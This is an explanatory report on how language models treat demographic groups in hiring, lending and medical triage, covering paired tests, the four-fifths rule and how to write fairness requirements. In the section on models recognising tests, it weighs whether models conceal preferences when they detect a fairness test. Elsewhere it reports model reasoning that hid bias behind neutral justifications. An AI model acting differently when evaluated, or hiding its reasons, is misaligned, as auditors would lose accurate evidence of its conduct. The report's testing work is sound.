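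The ratio can also look reassuring when most people get the favourable decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites US figures for 2023 in which lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a common type of home loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often, but the approval rates, 83.4% and 94.2%, have a ratio of 0.89, which easily passes the rule.

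Equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates either. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's scores have a standard deviation 10% smaller. A cutoff that passes 10% of the more spread-out group passes only 7.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.77, and a tester who compared only the averages would miss the disparity.

A deployer can't assume that a fairness result for a model's scores holds at every cutoff. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested résumés under Indian first names and found no overall difference in scores, but it found some differences for particular combinations of model and job. It recommends testing the model and the decision rule together for each kind of job.

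### Fair parts, unfair whole

In the bank that Ramadan and colleagues describe, a program that checks for money laundering passes its risk score to a program that sets credit limits. Both programs could pass a fairness review and still set unequal limits together. As an invented example, suppose the risk program adds 20 points for customers born in certain countries, and the credit program lowers the limit by £50 per point. Two customers with the same income would then get limits £1,000 apart because of where they were born.

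A reviewer of the risk program finds that it uses nationality and place of birth, but the bank can point to its legal duty to check customers. In a paired test of the credit program alone, a reviewer changes the nationality, holds the risk score fixed and sees the same credit limit both times. The difference in limits shows up only in a test that runs both programs together, from the customer's details to the credit limit. Ramadan and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who call fairness "a property of the software composed into its system".

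Ramadan and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in society, such as the one between hair length and sex, from those that software creates by passing processed data between programs. Engineers can find the second kind by tracing what each program sends to the next. Finding such a correlation doesn't settle whether the credit limits are lawful, and Ramadan and colleagues leave that question open. The justification for using nationality to detect money laundering isn't evidence of whether a customer will repay a loan.

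Small disparities can also accumulate over several stages. Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener, a recorded interview and a final review, and each stage advances women at 90% of the rate for men. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule by itself, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides software built on language models into a guardrail layer that enforces limits on what the system may accept, a layer that manages the model, and the surrounding application. A guardrail that misclassifies African American English as abuse would block a question before it reached the model, so the software could serve speakers of that dialect badly even if the model were perfectly fair.

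There is still little evidence on how disparities spread from one step to the next. *Instability Floors* (2026), which examines clinical agents (programs in which a model chooses actions), lists as future work an experiment on how a change at an earlier step affects later ones.

### Medical recommendations

Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published one of the largest tests of models' clinical advice in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

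Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The models also directed patients labelled as Black or homeless more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences, and the additional care could harm patients, since unnecessary procedures carry risks.

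Young and Matthews retested one area of medicine, pain relief, in November 2026. Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in patients from racial minorities, so models could have learned to do the same from medical text. Young and Matthews used 50 cases written by clinicians and six they wrote themselves. They presented each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, using either an explicit label or a name. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

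None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the whole study. On the clinicians' cases, no patient's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction within individual models, and all six favoured Black patients. The results for opioids are less precise. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

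The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's race did in any model. For the same white male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. A hospital that switched models could greatly change treatment for all its patients.

These results don't refute the 2025 study, because Omar and colleagues tested older models on a wider range of decisions, and their largest gaps involved income and sexual orientation, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Social circumstances still affect urgency ratings in newer triage tests. In one model examined in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), stating that a patient had stable housing lowered the urgency level in 18% of cases and raised it in under 1%. Stating that the patient was homeless or had unstable housing raised it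 in 16%. Labelling the patient Hispanic also changed the level in 16% of cases, but it rose in 9% and fell in 7%, which looks more like random variation than a consistent preference.

Some triage tests have found differences by race and sex. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports significant demographic preferences in many of the older models it tested. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, gave Asian men an average triage level of 3.10 and Black men 2.71, where 1 is the most urgent. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux in which identical cases received a lower-severity score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

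Young and Matthews report much larger figures for sex. In their earlier triage audit, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. But a model can also give different answers to exactly the same request, so these percentages alone don't measure bias.

### Mortgage decisions

In most mortgage tests before 2026, researchers told the model the applicant's race. One such test gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 experimental applications and found racial disparities. Real lenders are more likely to give a model a proxy for race, so Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of neighbourhood instead.

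The researchers started with real loan applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, all of which US lenders had denied in 2023. For each one, they found a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then made two versions of the application that differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. This produced 8,373 pairs. Four small open models assessed both versions in every pair under four sets of instructions, giving 267,936 evaluations.

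Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Its approval rate for the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions was 0.69 times its rate for the white-neighbourhood ones.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high can reduce them or dispute the figure, but "Other" doesn't tell her what to change or dispute. US lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons. A paired test that recorded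 only approvals and denials would have missed this disparity.

A version of Llama with extra training on finance cited credit history as a problem more often for applications in some minority neighbourhoods, although none of the applications contained credit information.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with instructions. The table shows the average gap in denial rates between the two versions, in percentage points.

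| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but the same instruction slightly widened Qwen's. A general instruction to be fair and obey lending law widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also led Qwen to give applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons for denial and to mark more of their denials "Other".

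These results probably overstate how unequally a careful lender's software would treat applicants. The applications included no credit scores or savings, so the models had little other information to use, and a lender could leave out the minority percentage. The neighbourhoods' incomes matched only approximately, so income may explain a small part of the gaps. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that three of the models had not been trained on, which may have made the fairness instructions in particular less effective.

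Vohra and Ravikiran found that applicants' names had no significant effect on lending decisions by the five larger models they tested. Their result and the neighbourhood result can both be right, because a name is a much weaker cue than a stated minority percentage, and the models also differ in size and age. The lending part of their study used only 12 credit files, and its rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

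### Assistants that know who is asking

A general assistant can treat people unequally without making any decision about them. OpenAI studied this in 2024 as "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot rather than to someone it evaluates. The company compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names, and had another language model judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences did, but even a small percentage can affect many conversations in a widely used product.

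OpenAI still runs such a test. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, includes a first-person fairness evaluation, and so does its card for GPT-5.6. In the GPT-5.6 card, it is the only evaluation under the heading of bias and takes up less than a page. A provider's test also can't cover what a deployer adds, such as a stored customer profile or the deployer's own documents. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that helps staff write to patients and uses systematically different language for some groups.

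OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes a test of the tool's advice on how urgently patients need care. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect on the advice, but the margins of error were wide enough to include medically important differences.

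A more serious general problem was that the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a shift in its recommendation were about 12 times as high, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. If families in one community tend to play down symptoms more than others do, that community would get worse advice even without any cue to race.

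### Rules written into program code

Developers also use language models to write software, so a model can influence decisions it doesn't make itself. Suppose a developer asks for a function that ranks applicants, and the model writes a rule that deducts 10 points from anyone over 55. The company might run that rule for years, and replacing the model would not remove the bias, because the rule is now in the company's own code.

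A rule that deducts points for career gaps would be harder to spot, because the code would never mention sex.

Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering*, warn that models can learn assumptions about gender or race from existing code and reproduce them. They add that bias tests designed for ordinary language work poorly on the logic of programs. For example, a line of code that subtracts 10 points contains no insult or stereotyped description for such a test to detect. The risk is plausible, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

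Generated code is in one respect easier to check than a model, because a developer can read the rule and a simple function always returns the same answer for the same input. Ramadan and colleagues describe Themis, a tool that generates test inputs from a description of what a program accepts and checks the outputs for discrimination. A paired test would reveal the age rule, since changing an applicant's age from 50 to 60 would lower the score by 10. The career-gap rule would go undetected if the tester changed only the applicant's sex.

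### Simulated decisions and effects on real people

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated decisions. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 chat model choose between hypothetical patients 30,618 times on a single day. Agarwal and colleagues used real mortgage applications, but no one gained or lost a home because of the models' answers. Simulations can isolate the effect of a name or neighbourhood, but they can't show how often businesses use a particular model and set of instructions, or what staff do with the answers.

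Human review could reduce a disparity or make it worse. A loan officer might notice that a denial for poor credit history isn't based on any credit record, or might trust the software and pass the reason on to the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the effect of human review. The Mount Sinai researchers planned to try models in hospitals to measure their effects.

The best-known cases of harm to real people, such as the hospital program that predicted costs instead of medical need, involved older kinds of software. The lawsuit against Workday may produce evidence about hiring. National lending figures record denials by race but don't show which decisions involved a language model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% for mortgage lenders using AI in 2024, but that includes many systems that are not language models.

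To measure real effects, an organisation would need to record together the model's answer, the staff member's decision, what happened to the person, and the person's group. The person's group is often the hardest of these to obtain. Ramadan and colleagues point out that EU law requires audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination, while data protection law discourages or forbids collecting much of the sensitive information such audits would use.

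## What tests of résumé screening have found, and why they disagree

Tests of résumé screening published since 2024 contradict one another. Some found that language models favour white applicants, others that they favour Black applicants, and others no difference. The results for men and women conflict in the same way, and two tests of the same model can find bias in opposite directions. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers varied and what they asked the model to do, so an employer needs to know both before it applies a published result to its own screener.

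### Fourteen models and a change of name

The best evidence of change over time comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested fourteen models dating from May 2023 to April 2026. For each of 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, they built four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model judged all 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time. In a second round, they compared men and women in 48,048 pairs, using thirteen of the models.

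The table shows the gaps for seven of the models, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model output "yes" more often for white names or for men, and a negative gap means it did so more often for Black names or for women.

| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
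| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is about the same as the one Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Of the twelve later models in the gender test, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

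Gao and colleagues suggest that models first reproduced the human pattern, then overcorrected, and have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that description, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The evidence for the first stage also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, because the test included no others from 2023.

The four-fifths rule would change which models appear to be a problem. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 90% of candidates with Black names and 92% of those with white names, a ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio just under the rule's threshold of 0.8, so only Haiku's gender gap would raise a warning.

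GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the second set of candidates extended the first. The paper does not explain this difference. Something other than the names may have changed between the two rounds for that model.

### Why only some pairs count

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two candidates got different answers. If the model says yes to both Emily and Lakisha, or no to both, the pair adds the same amount to each group's callback rate and cancels out of the difference. Let a be the number of pairs in which both candidates get a yes, b the number in which only the white-named candidate does, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the total. Then

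gap = (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, only the white-named candidate received a yes 953 times, and only the Black-named candidate did 443 times. The rate of yes answers was therefore higher for white-named candidates by (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. The test statistic measures how far the split is from even:

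χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 corrects slightly for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it cannot plausibly explain 185.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advert, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts, which gave a margin of error from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

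A model can often change its answer when the name changes without favouring either group. GPT-oss-120b answered differently for the two names in 2,803 pairs, about one in nine, but these discordant pairs split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. The test statistic was 0.5, so the model shows no detectable racial gap. Gemma 4 31B had only 547 discordant pairs, but they split 193 to 354 in favour of Black names, for a statistic of 46.8. Some of the differences may be random, even at the models' least random setting, but Gao and colleagues don't report repeating any requests, which would show how many.

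### A test that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to explain the conflicting results. In an earlier test on charitable aid, models had rated minority applicants slightly higher when given one request at a time, but ranked some of them lower when given several side by side. If models did the same in hiring, the format of the question could explain much of the disagreement.

One study used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put 40 different names on every profile. Its 36 planned comparisons were of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and of women's names with men's, in three formats for each of the three uses. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons, and the reversal did not appear.

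A result like this can mean there is no gap or that the test was too weak to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore calculated the smallest gap each part of the test would detect 80% of the time. They compared it with the gaps reported for charitable aid, which were 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale and 0.067 places in a ranking of four.

| Use | Smallest detectable gap, ratings | Smallest detectable gap, rankings |
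|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 points | 0.074 places |
| Lending | 0.042 points | 0.132 places |
| Triage | 0.026 points | 0.232 places |

The ratings were precise enough in all three uses. The rankings for lending and triage were not, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in charitable aid. The hiring figure for rankings is also slightly above 0.067, but the measured gap was so close to zero that the data rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. Vohra and Ravikiran achieved that precision by adding 3,000 ranking requests after seeing that their first result was too imprecise.

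They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

The hiring ratings show a hint of a gap in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on average, and scored higher in four of the five models. In the yes-or-no format, Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about one of the 600 decisions each group received. The test used only 12 profiles, so few may have been borderline enough for a name to change the answer, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of adverts.

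One large apparent penalty that Vohra and Ravikiran found in their data came from a mistake in the test's design. Under one rewording of the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower, but the schedule for that part of the test had put Black names on weaker applications more often. On the same applications, the effect of the rewording was about 0.01.

### When models recognise the test

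A model that detects a fairness test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. When a ranking request contained four copies of one profile under different names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also answered every such request with a tie.

The ties may simply reflect near-identical text, rather than models hiding their preferences after recognising a test, especially since the instructions allowed equal ranks. The models also tied every ranking in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described 89% of those as fairness tests too. Either way, a ranking of identical candidates reveals almost nothing about a model's preferences. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates who also differed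 in quality. The models described only 2% of those rankings as fairness tests.

The recognition figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings. They also chose it for 74% of rankings with no demographic difference, so listing it as an option probably prompted many of those responses.

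When the models described requests in their own words, they never called a request with only one application a fairness test. The gaps that Gao and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to be due to models recognizing a test, since their models were also given one candidate at a time.

### One model, three different results

Tests of GPT-3.5 disagree with one another, so the generation of the model does not explain the disagreements. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and assigned the names at random. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, instead asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions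 covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups.

| Test of GPT-3.5 | Question | Men and women | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women 0.45 points higher | Black men 0.30 points below white men; Black women 0.16 above white women |
| Gao and colleagues | Callback, yes or no | Men 1.92 percentage points more often | White names 2.12 percentage points more often |
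| Keita and colleagues | Annual salary | Men $1,130 higher | Differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups |

The tests used different résumés and instructions, and may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. But the preference for women in some tests clearly predates the 2024 models. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

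In An and colleagues' results, the penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women nearly cancel out, which leaves an overall race gap of only 0.07 points. Gao and colleagues compared candidates of the same sex within each pair but published only the race gap for men and women combined, so their data could contain a similar difference between the sexes.

If the pass mark in An and colleagues' test were 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women would pass 1.7 percentage points more often, white women 1.4 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most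 scored Black men lower.

A model can also favour different groups at different steps of hiring. GPT-4o-mini called back women more often in Gao and colleagues' test, but estimated salaries $899 higher for men in the recruiter version of Keita and colleagues' test. An employer that used it for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries. However, the two tests did not change the same details about the candidates.

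### Names, wording and other cues

Keita and colleagues varied the candidate's name, title, pronouns and description between the male and female versions. For example, one man was described as "technical" and a "technical lead", while the matching woman was "understanding" and a "people manager". When told to consider the entire profile, all five models gave men salaries 1% to 3% higher on average, whether the models acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

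To separate the causes, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and swapped the descriptions between the men and women. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they tested only the other four models. The descriptions used for men raised the salary in all four models and in both roles. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it by $911 to $1,208 in three models but had no detectable effect in GPT-4o-mini. Much of GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for men therefore came from the descriptions, some of which an employer could reasonably consider relevant to pay.

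Keita and colleagues also found that models can recognise a racial cue easily for one group and rarely for another. Asked to identify a candidate's background from the full profile, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white versions only 8%, usually answering that they could not tell.

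Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés without names for professional jobs in Sydney. They hinted at five backgrounds, such as Chinese, Indian or First Nations, through hobbies and community work, and listed English as the only language. When the hints were explicit, all nine models identified the background every time. When the hints were faint, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69%. Yet when the models scored the résumés, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer someone's background therefore won't necessarily penalise them for it.

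Evidence about caste in India is mixed. *Invisible Filters* (2025) put different names on transcripts of Indian job interviews and found no significant effect of caste or region on four models' scores. Gender had small effects on some measures, but they disappeared in direct comparisons between groups. The test covered 400 data points, so it could easily have missed small gaps.

*Can AI Judge You?* compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but it cites a 2025 working paper in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. In a parallel test of names common among US racial and ethnic groups, three of the four models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron 3 Ultra showed 29. Nemotron's median score for one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 under Hispanic men's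 names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

### Scores, forced choices and list position

A slight preference can barely affect the scores a model gives candidates, yet show clearly when the model has to choose between two of them. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped, so differences between the CVs could not produce a gender gap. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When the models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women still scored higher, but by a negligible amount.

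Rozado's result gives a selection-rate ratio of 43.1/56.9 = 0.76, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. But when a model has to choose between two equally good candidates, even a tiny preference decides which one it selects.

Chen and Xiao found a more extreme effect of the same kind. When their instructions forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio against an Anglo candidate was 0.39, which would suggest severe discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. In the forced choices, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also chose résumés with neutral extra text more often than those with hints of any of the five backgrounds, including the Anglo one.

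Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is poor evidence that the models would score minority applicants lower. But some employers have one interview slot and two equally good applicants. If they ask a model to choose, the way it breaks the tie affects who gets the interview. These employers would do better to choose at random.

Candidate order affects the results in most of these tests, but not always in the same direction. Most of Rozado's models favoured the first candidate, as did the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. The four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the second of two résumés, and two of them picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. So an employer can't assume that a position effect found in one model will hold in another.

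The wording of the instructions has had less consistent effects. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which models' acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect, but they tried only two rewordings, both for hiring.

### Realistic details

Many tests use short, generic instructions, whereas a real screener may include company documents and tell the model to be selective. Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared the two situations in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With simple prompts that included a warning against bias, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

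With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even though the warning was still there. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Their size changed unpredictably with the combination of details.

The gaps also appeared without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory), and the choice affected the models' decisions. This effect is harder to interpret than the effect of changing a name, because a college can signal more than race, including prestige. The reasoning the models wrote before answering contained neutral justifications and did not reveal the bias.

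Telling a model to be selective may expose a preference that was already there, much as a high cutoff does. Most of the models in Chen and Xiao's test shortlisted every candidate, so the test could not detect any disparity in their decisions. But most of the models in Gao and colleagues' test accepted a moderate share of candidates, and nearly all their race gaps were below 2 points, even though the models also saw the employer's name and location. Karvonen and Marks's test mainly added long descriptions of company culture and a demand for the top 10%, and other researchers have not yet shown which of these matters more.

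### Tests that cannot see a gap

Some findings of no bias come from tests too small to detect a real gap. In Gao and colleagues' race test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the discordant pairs (those in which the model's two decisions differed) split 404 to 571, a highly significant difference. With a tenth as many pairs in the same proportions, the split would be about 40 to 57, and the McNemar statistic would be 16²/97 = 2.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

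A yes-or-no question can also miss differences that a score would show. *Can AI Judge You?* removed three required qualifications from a résumé for each of 14 jobs. The average score Nemotron 3 Ultra gave fell for all 14, but it shortlisted the candidate less often for only two. If removing three required qualifications rarely changes the answer, a yes-or-no question may also miss the effect of a name.

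A model can even pass a bias test because it is bad at screening résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that some that appeared unbiased could not properly evaluate a résumé and relied on matching keywords. A screener that ignores most of a résumé may treat applicants' names equally, but an employer has no reason to use it.

Large differences between individual scores can wrongly suggest bias, because examples picked from thousands of scores cannot establish that a model prefers either group. In *Can AI Judge You?*, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron 3 Ultra produced an equally large difference in the other direction for another pair of names.

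### Whether post-training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues attribute the shift from favoring white names to favoring Black names to changes in post-training. VoxDev's summary of An and colleagues' work also suggests that efforts to remove bias may have overcompensated. This is plausible, since providers train models not to discriminate and could easily overshoot. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 on people's ratings, so the use of post-training can't by itself account for the difference between GPT-3.5 and later models, and the content or strength of that training must have changed.

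Gao and colleagues say that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, and they take this as further evidence of a common cause. But the correlation calculated from their published gaps is only about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and it is close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

This explanation can be true even if post-training leaves stereotyped word associations largely intact, as Yahia and colleagues found. Their finding concerns sentence preferences in small open models, while the hiring tests measured decisions, mostly by larger models. Post-training could change a model's decisions without removing the associations.

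*Can AI Judge You?* found that four models produced gender and caste imbalances when asked to invent names for people in various jobs, but showed no significant caste gap when they judged a résumé against a job description. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, while women made up at least 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes made up 8% to 11% of the invented names, although these groups are about 29% of India's population.

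Older results from a different kind of model also fit this account. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. These models match résumés to a job description but do not answer questions about a candidate. HR Dive reports that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Their output may reflect associations in the training text more closely than a chat model's yes-or-no answer does, but the models and methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

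A direct test would give one model the same hiring question, résumés and names before and after post-training. None of these hiring tests did this. Gao and colleagues compared finished models that differ in training text, size and design as well as post-training. Size may matter, because Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap.

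## How to write a fairness requirement that can be tested

Published hiring tests disagree partly because each one measured something different. A company that wants to hold its own screener to a standard therefore has to write down a fairness requirement before testing. The requirement specifies whom the software must treat alike, in what respect, by what measure and within what limit.

Many requirements specify none of this. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a loan approval system that must ensure "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". "Treated fairly" could mean equal approval rates, equal rates of wrongful refusal, or the same rules for everyone. "Financial background" could cover income, employment history or place of residence, each of which can be a proxy for a protected characteristic. Read literally, the requirement would also stop a lender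 from assessing loans, because the lender has to look at income to judge whether someone can repay.

One team could meet this requirement by approving rich and poor applicants at the same rate, and another by refusing everyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income, which would exclude far more of the poor. Ramadan and colleagues also object that the wording ignores lending law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists the characteristics a lender may not hold against an applicant, and the requirement mentions none of them.

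### The elements of a requirement

Ramadan and colleagues propose that every fairness requirement should settle four things:

1. the people it protects
2. the protected characteristics that should not normally affect their treatment
3. the attributes that the software may use because there is a reasonable justification, even if their use disadvantages a protected group
4. the notion of fairness that applies, such as demographic parity.

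A better requirement for personal loans might be that the system may use applicants' income and existing debts but must not wrongly refuse women more often than men.

The third element is easy to leave out, and many disputes are about it. Ramadan and colleagues describe a loan program that sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, younger applicants will mostly get the second model. The lender can justify using income to judge whether someone can repay, but that doesn't automatically justify using it to choose which model assesses them. The requirement therefore has to list each attribute with the purpose that justifies using it.

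For software built on a language model, the requirement also has to identify the use, the instructions and the model version it covers. The same model can treat groups differently under different instructions, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes an audit procedure for insurance prices that records the model version with every price and collects all the prices within a short period, in case the model changes during the test.

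Someone also has to be responsible for the result. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), which examines how bias can enter organisations' decisions, derives requirements about people as well as software, including who is responsible, who reviews decisions independently, and whether staff can trace which text an AI system wrote. It also warns against controls out of proportion to the risk. Finally, the requirement should list the events that require a new test, since a result applies only to the software and applicants the company tested.

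### How large a difference to allow

Nearly any system would fail a requirement of zero difference between groups if tested on enough data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends setting an allowable disparity in advance and testing whether the actual disparity exceeds it. Its test covers only disparities against a group chosen beforehand. A hiring requirement should cover disparities in both directions, because most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women and Black applicants.

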